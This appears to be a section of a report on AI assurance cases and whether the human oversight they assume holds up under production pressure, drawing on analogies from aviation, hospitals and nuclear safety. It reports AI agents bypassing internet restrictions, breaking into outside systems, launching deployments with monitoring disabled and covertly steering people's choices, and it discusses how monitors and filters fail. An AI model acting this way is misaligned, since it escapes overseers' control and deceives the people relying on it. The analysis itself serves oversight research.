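In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build on DeepMind's case. They invented a company called RobotCorp that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which share a workspace with people. Over 12 weeks, four people played the safety experts and the decision-maker.

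DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp, partly because it assumed oversight inside Google, and customers who buy the model don't get Google's reviewers with it. RobotCorp therefore needed its own argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, meaning one that relies on safeguards around the model.

Its main claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty. The three months limit only how long the agent works under the claim, and harm counts if it occurs at any time in the life of a product built with the agent's code. The team divided the permitted risk as follows.

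| Source of harm | Highest permitted probability | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 | |

The team therefore left the arguments covering three-quarters of the permitted risk for somebody else to write. It also gave the whole scheming allowance of 1 in 40,000 to harm through the robots' software, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might cause by other routes, such as interfering with RobotCorp's finance systems. Barrett and colleagues say they had not yet settled this division. They also list the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open defeater.

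To meet the limit for the robots' software, RobotCorp relies mainly on checks that catch harmful code before anyone merges it and on physical safeguards in the robots. Let $E$ be the share of harmful changes that the checks catch, and $f$ the chance that a harmful change gets past the physical safeguards and causes unacceptable harm. If the agent submits one harmful change, the company needs

$$(1 - E)\,f \le \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

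The draft gives no value for either. If $f$ were 1 in 1,000, the checks would have to catch at least 97.5% of harmful changes. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people rejected 13.6% of them. The comparison is rough because commands are not code changes, but if the checks caught 89% of harmful changes, a single harmful change would carry a risk of 1.1 in 10,000, which exceeds RobotCorp's limit for all causes together.

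Software enforces some of RobotCorp's checks, such as blocking any change that doesn't match an approved requirement. Others depend on people following the rules. Two people have to review each safety-relevant change, and they first have to judge it without seeing the agent's explanation. After any update to the model, its permissions or the software around it, the agent can propose changes but can't merge them until staff have tested it again. All these checks slow a company that adopted the agent to work faster. One team member, playing the decision-maker, admitted they lacked confidence about "how human overseers will actually behave under throughput pressure".

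The team first copied DeepMind's assumption that oversight would work as well on AI systems as on people. They withdrew it because it stated no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with the catch rate $E$, which may turn out to be too low, but RobotCorp could find that out before relying on it.

### When the safety staff want to use the agent

RobotCorp's case also depends on the premise that the agent has no part in writing, reviewing or deciding on the safety case. An agent that helped with these tasks could leave out a hazard or make weak evidence sound stronger. The claim requires this exclusion to be "enforced and monitored rather than asserted". By the draft's own account, the premise isn't true yet, because an open defeater states that the exclusion is currently a policy without a mechanism behind it, so forbidden use might go undetected.

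The safety staff would have a strong motive to break the rule. If the agent doubles the amount of robot software, the staff have twice as much to assess, and they can't use the agent to help. Some would probably ask it to tidy up a paragraph of the hazard analysis, and later to draft one. They would be better placed than most people to understand the rule, but the conference reviewers were too, and they used language models after agreeing not to.

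Barrett and colleagues rate this defeater as moderate and think monitoring might solve it. RobotCorp could remove the agent's access to the safety team's files and log every attempt to use the agent on them. That would cover the company's own agent, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from pasting text from the files into another chatbot at home.

The draft also has an open defeater, which is that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues don't think more evidence can resolve it. The three-month limit helps only if RobotCorp examines what its employees actually do before each renewal, instead of having a manager just sign for another three months.

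RobotCorp is fictional, so nobody has gathered evidence for these controls. The team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more safety work, and the draft is good enough for that decision. It is useful mainly because it states the compliance premises explicitly enough for someone to test them.

### Safeguards with no named owner

A real company also needs someone responsible for each safeguard. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) searched the public record for who holds these responsibilities. They used AI developers' published policies and reports, along with current law, to describe a generic company that uses a coding agent internally, then analysed that company with three methods from safety engineering.

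They found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent
- reporting incidents

If no one is specifically responsible for pausing the agent, everyone who is worried can reasonably wait for someone else to do it, and whoever pauses it takes the blame for the delay.

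The public documents also describe software that blocks commands outside an approved list, but not who maintains the list. People review individual code changes, so they could easily miss that the list had gained fifty exceptions over a year.

Carlucci and colleagues also found a gap in who controls the scale of deployment. One named role has the authority to widen it by allowing temporary use before an audit, but no named role has the authority to narrow it. Leaving out the authority to narrow deployment is worse than leaving out the authority to widen it, because narrowing takes away a tool that staff have come to depend on. Widening gives them a new tool at once, so they will find someone to approve it without much help from a policy.

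Carlucci and colleagues also describe how a company's safeguards could loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the number of changes grows. Each decision may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the need for output and fatigue with false alarms, so they reduce protection at the same time.

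The combined effect can be much larger than any one person sees. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 1 harmful action in 10, so that 1 in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each then loosens until it misses 1 in 5, the figure becomes 1 in 125:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{125}$$

The risk is eight times higher, though the manager of each safeguard has seen its miss rate only double. The risk rises further if the safeguards also begin to miss the same actions.

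A new model could open a similar gap overnight, because staff set up the monitoring for the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues' analysis rests on public documents and doesn't show that such drift has occurred at any company. The companies may have owners for all four control actions without naming them in those documents. One of the three methods is meant for observing people at work, but they could apply it only to descriptions of how the work should be done. They say confirming the drift would require operational records that only the developers have. Their findings are best treated as questions for a company to answer. Until it does, an outsider has no grounds for assuming that anyone maintains these safeguards.

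### How much agent activity people review

Developers have published some figures about one safeguard, monitoring their agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes from these figures that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

The companies did not publish this percentage themselves. Anthropic reported that its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, a transcript being the record of what an agent did in a session. It also reported that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. The total must therefore be between 50 and 100 million a week. People read about 50 of them, which is at most

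$$\frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%$$

or one in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to a person for review. Both estimates depend on rounded figures, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform.

AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so the 50 that people read are the ones the filters rate as most worrying, not a random sample. Reading them could be more useful than reading a million transcripts at random if the filters work well, but if they don't, even the most diligent reviewer will never see the dangerous transcript. The figures therefore show that this safeguard depends mainly on the filters, and provide very little evidence about whether employees are cutting corners. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test the summarising and human review steps extensively.

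The figures also don't measure code review, so 0.0001% is not the share of AI-written code that people check. A code reviewer reads a proposed change before someone merges it, whereas a transcript reviewer usually looks at a session after it has ended. Carlucci and colleagues treat the two as separate controls. An engineer at the pump firm could read every line the AI model wrote without ever opening a transcript, and an agent that copied patient records to an outside server while working on a change might leave no trace in the code. An assurance case that needs both kinds of review therefore needs separate evidence for each.

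There is some evidence that code review has weakened at AI companies too. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The warning doesn't include a figure for how often this happens.

### Why the remaining human steps look expensive

Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over more and more of the human work, and they base this on a rule about computers that Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If AI does a share $a$ of a project and makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

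$$\frac{1}{(1 - a) + a/s}$$

Even if AI instantly does the work that used to take a fraction $a$ of the project's time, the project can't become more than $1/(1-a)$ times faster, because the human part still takes as long as before.

In a hypothetical research project that needs 100 hours of work, writing code and running tests take 70 hours, and AI agents cut this to 1 hour. People still spend 10 hours choosing experiments, 10 reviewing the results and 10 deciding whether to go ahead, so the project now takes 31 hours. The table shows what happens if the company hands the three remaining steps to AI agents one after another and the agents do them almost instantly. The last column assumes that the experiments also need 20 hours of computing time that nobody can shorten.

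| Step handed over | Project time | Speed-up from this step | Speed-up with 20 hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing results | 31 to 21 hours | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Choosing experiments | 21 to 11 hours | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | 11 hours to 1 | 11 times | 1.5 times |

Each step saves the same 10 hours, but the last one makes the project 11 times faster. The temptation to remove a human check therefore grows as the company removes the others, even if the check takes no longer than before. This weakens any safety argument that relies on one final human decision as the safeguard.

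The last column shows how much the argument depends on people being the bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues describe computing power as a clear limit on AI progress. If experiments have to wait for computers, people can review results in the meantime without slowing the work much. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model's sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input, but an idle session may not delay anything important if the same person is busy with five others. The pressure is probably real, but weaker than the simple version of the argument implies.

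As of November 2026, people at these companies still chose the broad direction of research and made the major decisions on whether to go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic, in a filing with the US financial regulator that month, said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but had not yet said which ones. Human approval may also be a weaker check than it appears. In a trial they describe, people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

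### Promises to stop

A rule that requires a developer to stop work altogether is usually the most expensive to follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to use as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

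There is a reasonable argument for that exception. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the most capable models will come from companies that didn't stop, and the public may be no safer. But the exception removes the pledge when a pause would set the company back most, since with a large lead Anthropic could pause for a month and still be ahead. An assurance case that relied on the old pledge would have lost that support in February, although nobody at Anthropic had broken a rule.

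Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

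These decisions are evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes give up output for safety. However, they came after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped restrictions, when politicians and the press were paying attention. A safety case usually depends on a company stopping sooner, in response to a warning that outsiders can't see. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when it was safe to resume, so the pauses are better evidence that they are willing to stop than that they would follow a fixed rule.

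The September incident also shows that detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. The training run ended 2.5 hours after that. Carlucci and colleagues had identified late shutdown as a hazard, for instance because the organisation's decision procedure takes too long. People may want to be sure before stopping a training run because doing so is expensive, though the delay could equally have had a technical cause.

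In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A safety argument based on monitoring therefore has to show both that the agents can't switch it off and that employees won't.

### What outside audits could add

An outside auditor gains nothing from an early release, so audits could make it more likely that somebody notices when a company breaks its own rules. California approved a law on independent verification organisations in September 2026, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar aim. California and New York also require developers by law to publish safety frameworks or reports. Pistillo and colleagues find that current and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to give specific information about how much work, review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents. On 16 November a California state agency recommended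 mandatory reporting on how far AI research is automated, which would fill part of that gap.

Auditors can't do much without access. Pistillo and colleagues describe what they consider the most extensive independent assessment so far, which the evaluation organisation METR conducted at Anthropic and published in November 2026. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped midway. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries of how their safeguards perform and give the full records to a designated auditor in confidence. A law could require this, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can withhold the most important records.

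## Where compliance has lasted, and why

Most of the cases so far are rules that failed, so they are a biased sample. Airlines depend on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers following thousands of procedures, many of which cost time or fuel. The *Safety Report* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists only 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, and 8 of them were fatal. If people always stopped following rules that slowed their work, flying ought to be much more dangerous.

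Better engines and automatic warnings explain part of the airlines' safety record, so it doesn't measure compliance. But airlines have also spent decades finding out what their pilots actually do.

### Silence below 10,000 feet

In 1974 an Eastern Air Lines jet hit the ground short of the runway at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing more than 70 people. Its pilots had been chatting about politics and used cars as they descended through patchy fog. In 1981 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced what pilots call the sterile-cockpit rule. The rule, *Flight crewmember duties* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows pilots to do only what the safe operation of the aircraft requires during critical phases of flight, which include taxiing, take-off, landing and almost all other flying below 10,000 feet. Pilots can't eat, read a magazine or hold non-essential conversations during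 these phases.

The sterile cockpit rule makes pilots put up with some boredom and delay paperwork, so it is much easier to follow than a rule about reading code. According to ASRS Directline, a NASA safety bulletin, the rule reduced hazards from distraction, but by 1993 newer reports suggested that pilots were following it less closely. In the Directline article *The Sterile Cockpit*, Robert Sumwalt reviewed 63 reports of problems linked to breaches of the rule. In 48% of them an aircraft had strayed from its altitude, and in 14% it had gone off course. He thought most pilots broke the rule without meaning to, which would make these breaches lapses rather than violations. Nobody can work out a compliance rate from such reports, because pilots choose whether to send them in.

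### Giving up punishment to get information

The reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't fine a pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days. In Becker's terms, the FAA learns a lot by giving up the penalty $F$, and it loses little because the chance of detection $\pi$ was tiny anyway. But the protection doesn't cover deliberate breaches, which are the biggest concern for a safety argument that assumes compliance. Airlines must also run their own voluntary, non-punitive reporting systems, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

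Many airlines also routinely analyse recorded flight data. Software compares each flight's speed, height and rate of descent with set limits, so the airline learns about a dangerously fast approach even if neither pilot mentions it. The data won't show whether the pilots read a checklist or recited it from memory, so airlines put observers in the cockpit to check.

### What the observers saw

In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a routine flight and records their errors and how they handle them. According to Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005), pilots are willing to take part because the airline and the pilots' union sponsor the audit together, crews can refuse, and observers record no names or flight numbers.

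By 2013 the company that runs most of these audits had more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Crews deliberately broke at least one procedure on 49% of the flights, as Werfelman (2013) reports in *Intentionally Noncompliant*. For example, they left out altitude callouts or went through checklists from memory. Some crews discussed breaking a procedure even with the observer present, but others presumably behaved better than usual, so the true figure may be higher.

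This doesn't mean that pilots follow procedures only half the time. Suppose a flight offers 100 occasions to break a procedure, and the crew follows it on 99.33% of them, independently each time. The chance of a flight with no breach is then

$$0.9933^{100} \approx 0.51$$

Pilots can therefore have a very high compliance rate and still break a rule on every other flight. An assurance case would probably be right to say that pilots usually follow procedures, but wrong to say that they always do.

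Crews that never deliberately broke a procedure made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight. Crews with one deliberate breach made 3.9, and those with two or more made 7.5, although all three groups faced about the same number of outside problems, such as bad weather. Breaking procedures may lead to errors, or less capable crews may do more of both, and the averages don't show which.

Most errors do no harm because somebody catches them. In one example from Flight Safety Digest, a first officer typed the wrong waypoint into the navigation computer before departure, and the crew found it during a routine cross-check. Air traffic controllers and cockpit warnings catch other errors. But a cross-check is also a procedure that pilots can skip, and a crew that skips it loses that protection against its next error.

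### The rule that pilots rarely follow

An approach is stable if the aircraft has the right speed, path and rate of descent by a set height. In LOSA, that height is 1,000 feet above the airport in poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon an unstable approach and try again, which uses more fuel, delays the flight and may embarrass the pilot.

Pilots had an unstable approach on 4% of the observed flights. They abandoned only 3% of these approaches, landed uneventfully from 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centre of the runway in the other 10%. If the airlines' limits matched LOSA's, pilots broke the rule to abandon unstable approaches about 97% of the time. The rule that slowed work most had by far the worst compliance in the audit, in an industry that people often cite as proof that such rules can last. About nine in ten of the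 pilots who continued had no trouble, which gave them the false reassurance described earlier.

Several airlines did much better, with unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. They typically asked pilots to be stable by 1,500 feet, which left more time to correct the speed, and talked to pilots afterwards about what went wrong. Pilots then had to choose less often whether to follow a rule that would delay them, so safety depended less on their choosing correctly. Another airline found in its second audit that unstable approaches continued below 1,000 feet had fallen by 70% in three years. It had revised its procedures and trained its pilots in handling errors, and the audits can't show which of these helped. Still, the result is evidence that an organisation can reverse drift if it measures ordinary work and acts on what it finds.

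Aviation's record isn't guaranteed to last either. In *Foundation Annual Safety Report Warns of Rising Risks* (2025), Flight Safety Foundation blamed lapses in compliance with standards and procedures for eroding safety, though it gave no compliance rate.

### Aircraft carriers, control rooms and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious failures. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. People now call such places high-reliability organisations.

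An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, often at night, and many of the crew are young and will leave within a few years. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) attributed the carriers' safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. In air traffic control, the group saw colleagues come over to watch alongside a controller whose traffic was building up.

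Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm (1995) tell a story about a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day, his officers commended him at a ceremony on deck, even though his report had taken away a great deal of flying time.

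The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. None had ever gone off by accident, but he found a long series of close calls in military archives.

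During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, staff at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were rushing to get new missiles ready. According to Sagan, they seriously breached the safety rules by rigging the launch system so that they could fire the missiles on their own. When investigators came afterwards, somebody altered the evidence so that senior officers wouldn't find out. Production pressure, in this case the pressure to be ready for war, explains the breach, and secrecy kept the organisation from learning about it.

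Each side has a problem with its sample. The Berkeley group picked organisations because they had good records, so it couldn't tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Sagan collected near misses, and a critic could answer that layered safeguards had kept each one from becoming a disaster. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how certain organisations work and had never claimed that these habits prevent all accidents.

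Aircraft carriers show that people under intense pressure can keep following rules for years, even when those rules slow their work. But the Navy pays for the lost flying time, and no competitor gains from it. A company citing carriers in an assurance case would have to show that it also thanks people for stopping work. It would also need more evidence than a good record in its own files, given what happened at Malmstrom.

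### When the hospitals stopped monitoring

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015; published in full in 2017) tested whether watching people more closely stops them cutting corners on hand-washing. The study followed 71 units at 42 hospitals for up to three and a half years, covering more than 20 million occasions when staff should have washed. The dispensers read staff badges, as in the study of 12-hour shifts. The units switched the system on at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from a general trend.

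Hand-washing compliance rose from about 40% to about 55% when hospital staff wore RFID badges that monitored it, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*. Dispenser use peaked in month 20. By the third year, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, it had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before the badges. The researchers estimated that the whole gain would take about ten years to disappear, but that extrapolates far beyond their three years of data. Units where staff already washed more often gained more from the badges, which suggests that monitoring works better where good habits already exist.

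Nine units then stopped tracking individuals. Compliance fell below its level before monitoring began.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai's explanation is that fear of a penalty had replaced staff's own reasons for washing. On this account, the badges raised $\pi F$ in the earlier inequality but slowly reduced $m$, so removing them left staff with less reason to wash than they had at the start. She added that the data couldn't show what staff were thinking. The nine units didn't stop using the badges at random, and their managers may have been losing interest in hand hygiene anyway. Staff may also have taken the badges' removal as a sign that nobody cared any more. Whichever explanation is right, the pump firm shouldn't log reading times for a year, see good results and switch the logging off.

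### A surgical checklist that worked in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking for allergies, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it at eight hospitals around the world and reported large improvements. Hospitals elsewhere adopted it quickly, and Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations from before and after hospitals there introduced checklists.

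| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients who died, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Patients with complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The result is compatible with the checklist cutting the odds of death by up to 20%, but not with the cut of nearly half in the earlier study.

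Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist for at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they supplied that figure themselves, knowing that the government would publish it. Typically, a nurse in the operating theatre decided whether the team had completed the list. A team that stopped to discuss every item counted the same as one whose nurse ticked the boxes while the surgeon was already cutting. If teams really used the checklist as often as hospitals reported, it had failed. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reported that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, wrote a sceptical editorial on the study.

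Researchers at a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory found that teams had fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the list. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this, presumably because teams skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

One can make a rough guess at what real use in Ontario might have been. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, whenever a team uses it fully, and does nothing otherwise. The fall in Ontario from 0.71% to 0.65% is about 8%, which would correspond to full use in

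$$\frac{0.08}{0.47} \approx 17\%$$

of operations. That is very far from 98%. It is also a guess built on a fall that may be pure chance, and on an effect that Haynes and colleagues may have overestimated. They had no control group, their teams knew researchers were studying them, and several of their hospitals were much poorer than Ontario's. Even there, teams carried out all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients, up from 34%.

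The studies that found large benefits usually combined the checklist with team training or a wider programme, and Ontario required no formal team training. So we can't tell from the 98% compliance rate whether the checklist doesn't work or people don't really use it. Anyone who quotes a compliance rate in an assurance case needs to explain who counted, what they counted, and what they stood to lose from a low number.

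### When breaking the rule is the right decision

In January 2009 an airliner lost nearly all thrust from both engines after hitting geese over New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the checklist called for it. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. US accident investigators concluded that starting the unit early had improved the outcome by keeping electrical power available.

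Sidney Dekker (2003) argued that cases like this are ordinary. No procedure can cover every situation, so people can cause accidents either by sticking to a rule that no longer fits or by adapting it without knowing enough. Hollnagel makes a similar point about everyday adjustments. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, contrast two views of rules. In the first, experts write the rules in advance, workers follow them, and managers suppress violations. In the second, the workers are the experts, and part of their skill is knowing how to adapt a rule. Hale and Borys want organisations to combine the two.

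*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticises the school of thought to which Hollnagel and Dekker belong. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that safety management has moved too far from rules and that workers need the simplicity rules provide, according to AMSJ's *Rules*. Hindsight can also make departing from rules look safer than it is. People remember Sullenberger because his departure from the checklist order worked, but nobody has counted the pilots who changed the order and made things worse.

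Whether to let someone depart from a rule depends a lot on what they can see. Sullenberger knew his engines had failed and would soon find out whether his decision had worked. An engineer who approves a change without reading it doesn't know whether it contains a fault, and may never find out. It also matters whether anyone else is relying on the rule, as the Black Hawk crews in Iraq were. Personal gain matters too, because an engineer who skips the reading and goes home early may sincerely believe this was professional judgement.

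Full compliance is the wrong goal if following the rule exactly would cause unforeseen harm. The sterile-cockpit rule can make cabin crew hesitate to tell the pilots about a technical problem, so airlines have to teach them when to interrupt. Full compliance is also the wrong goal if it takes effort away from more important work, as with the pump firm's corrections to the help text. The firm should then write a narrower rule that engineers can follow every time, instead of leaving each of them to decide privately what to skip.

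US aviation law explicitly allows a captain to deviate from the flying rules as far as an emergency requires, but the captain must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. An assurance case can allow for exceptions like these because people can count them and judge whether they were justified.

### Five conditions, and a failure of each

Where rules that slow work have lasted, some combination of five things seems to have been present: the rule slowed work only a little, other people could see breaches, colleagues objected to breaches, managers accepted the lost output, and somebody outside the organisation checked. Nobody has tested this list properly, and none of the five is enough alone.

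An altitude callout takes about a second, yet omitting one was among pilots' most common deliberate breaches in the LOSA data. People may skip even a quick step if they notice no benefit from it on an ordinary day. Breaking an easy rule can also contribute to a disaster. In 2009 the pilots of a Colgan Air flight broke the sterile-cockpit rule by chatting during their descent towards Buffalo, New York, and later failed to notice that their speed was dropping. Fifty people died, and investigators listed the breach as a contributing factor.

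The hospital badges showed managers which staff had missed hand-washing. Staff still didn't wash their hands on nearly half of the occasions when they should have. Seeing a breach helps only if somebody acts on it, and a manager can't discuss each of thousands of missed washes with the nurse concerned.

Every airliner has a second pilot whose job includes speaking up. According to Werfelman, second pilots were more likely to speak up when an outside problem, such as a difficult instruction from air traffic control, had made the approach unstable. They tended to keep quiet when the cause was the other pilot's poor flying, which was more common. Colleagues can easily enforce a rule when nobody is to blame. In the pump firm, an engineer might happily remind a teammate that a change still needs a review, but hesitate to say that the teammate's last five reviews were obviously careless.

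In 2002 NASA's managers grounded the whole shuttle fleet for months because of cracks in the fuel lines. But by then they regarded foam strikes as routine, so after foam struck a booster that October, they launched again a month later. Columbia was lost on the next flight after that.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had federal inspectors on site. Staff were required to clean acid deposits off the reactor's lid and inspect the metal underneath, but had left deposits there for years. In late 2001 the US nuclear regulator wanted plants like Davis-Besse to look for cracks by the end of the year, then allowed this one to run until February. When workers examined the lid, they found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving a liner less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed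 the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The owner later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information. An outside body can therefore come to share the productivity incentive of the organisation it checks, and it learns little about actual conditions if it relies on that organisation's reports.

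## How an organisation can test its own assurance case

The pump firm can check whether its safety argument relies too heavily on engineers reading code without waiting for an auditor or an accident. It can work out how often engineers could skip the reading before its safety claim became false, then measure how often they do skip it.

The table sets out a six-step procedure. Each step borrows from a method already in use, but no standard combines these methods, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

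| Step | Established method | Untested extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every premise that needs continued human action | Assurance cases record assumptions and defeaters | Marking the premises that people gain by breaking |
| 2. Ask who gains by breaking each one, and how much | A standard for machine guards, ISO 14119, has a table for this | Using the table for rules, and counting managers' gains |
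| 3. Measure the real compliance rate | Airlines and hospitals observe ordinary work | Finding out whether somebody has read something |
| 4. Recalculate the claim at lower rates | Engineers vary one input to see how far a result moves | Treating compliance as that input |
| 5. Find premises that would fail together | Engineers look for shared causes of equipment failure | Treating a deadline as the shared cause |
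| 6. Enforce the rule, make it cheaper, monitor it or weaken the claim | German guidance on machine guards covers much of this | Weakening the claim when the other remedies fall short |

### Finding the premises

Sentences like "all changes are reviewed" and "alerts are investigated" don't mention people, so a reader can mistake them for descriptions of equipment. The firm can rewrite each one with a person as its subject, then ask whether it would still be true if that person stopped making an effort. The flow limiter would still work, but nobody would be reviewing the changes.

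For the pump firm, this would probably turn up at least five premises:

- Engineers read every AI-written change.
- Testers run the full set of tests before each release, including late ones.
- The administrator leaves the merge lock on.
- Somebody investigates each alert from the software that monitors the AI model.
- A manager re-examines the assurance case when the firm switches to a new model.

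The firm could easily overlook the manager's job because it concerns the assurance case rather than the pump. If the firm can't say who does one of these jobs, it has found a gap before measuring anything.

### Rating the motive to break a rule

ISO 14119 covers interlocks, such as the guard-door switches on machine tools. An annex to the current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), deals with people's motives for defeating interlocks. The annex gives guidance but sets no requirements.

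DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains how to use the rating method, which DGUV, the German accident insurers' body, developed. An assessor takes one protective device at a time and lists every task done at the machine. For each task, the assessor asks somebody who knows the machine whether the operating mode they would use is approved for the task, and whether the task is possible without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the assessor rates the incentive to defeat the device as high and goes on to the next task.

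If both answers are yes, the assessor imagines working without the device and marks each benefit 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for substantial. *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, lists benefits including faster work, better visibility, less physical effort and fewer interruptions. The incentive is low only if every mark is 0, and a single + makes it "present".

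The device then gets the worst rating of any task. DGUV rules out averaging because someone who defeats a guard to clear a jam may leave it defeated for the rest of the week. It also warns that a rating of "present" can't predict whether anyone will tamper with the device, which depends partly on whether the company tolerates tampering.

Here is how the pump firm might adapt the table to its reading rule, with invented ratings.

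| Kind of change | Can engineers follow the rule and still do the job? | Skipping saves time | Skipping avoids interrupting other work | Skipping helps meet the release date | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to the help text | Yes | + | + | 0 | Present |
| Long change to the dose software | Yes | ++ | ++ | ++ | Present |
| Urgent fix at night with no reviewer on duty | No | | | | High |

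The rule as a whole rates high because of the urgent fixes, even if the firm makes only three a year. DGUV's reason for using the worst value applies less directly here, since skipping one read doesn't leave the next change unread. But the habit could spread to other changes, so the firm would be wise to put a reviewer on call at night.

The ratings are also rather coarse. The help text and the dose software are both rated "present", though skipping the read might save two minutes on the help text and an hour on the dose software. The firm should therefore record the minutes saved as well. It should also add a column for what the manager gains, because a manager who benefits from unread changes is unlikely to look for them. The engineers who do the reviews are the best people to fill in the table, preferably anonymously.

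### Measuring the real rate

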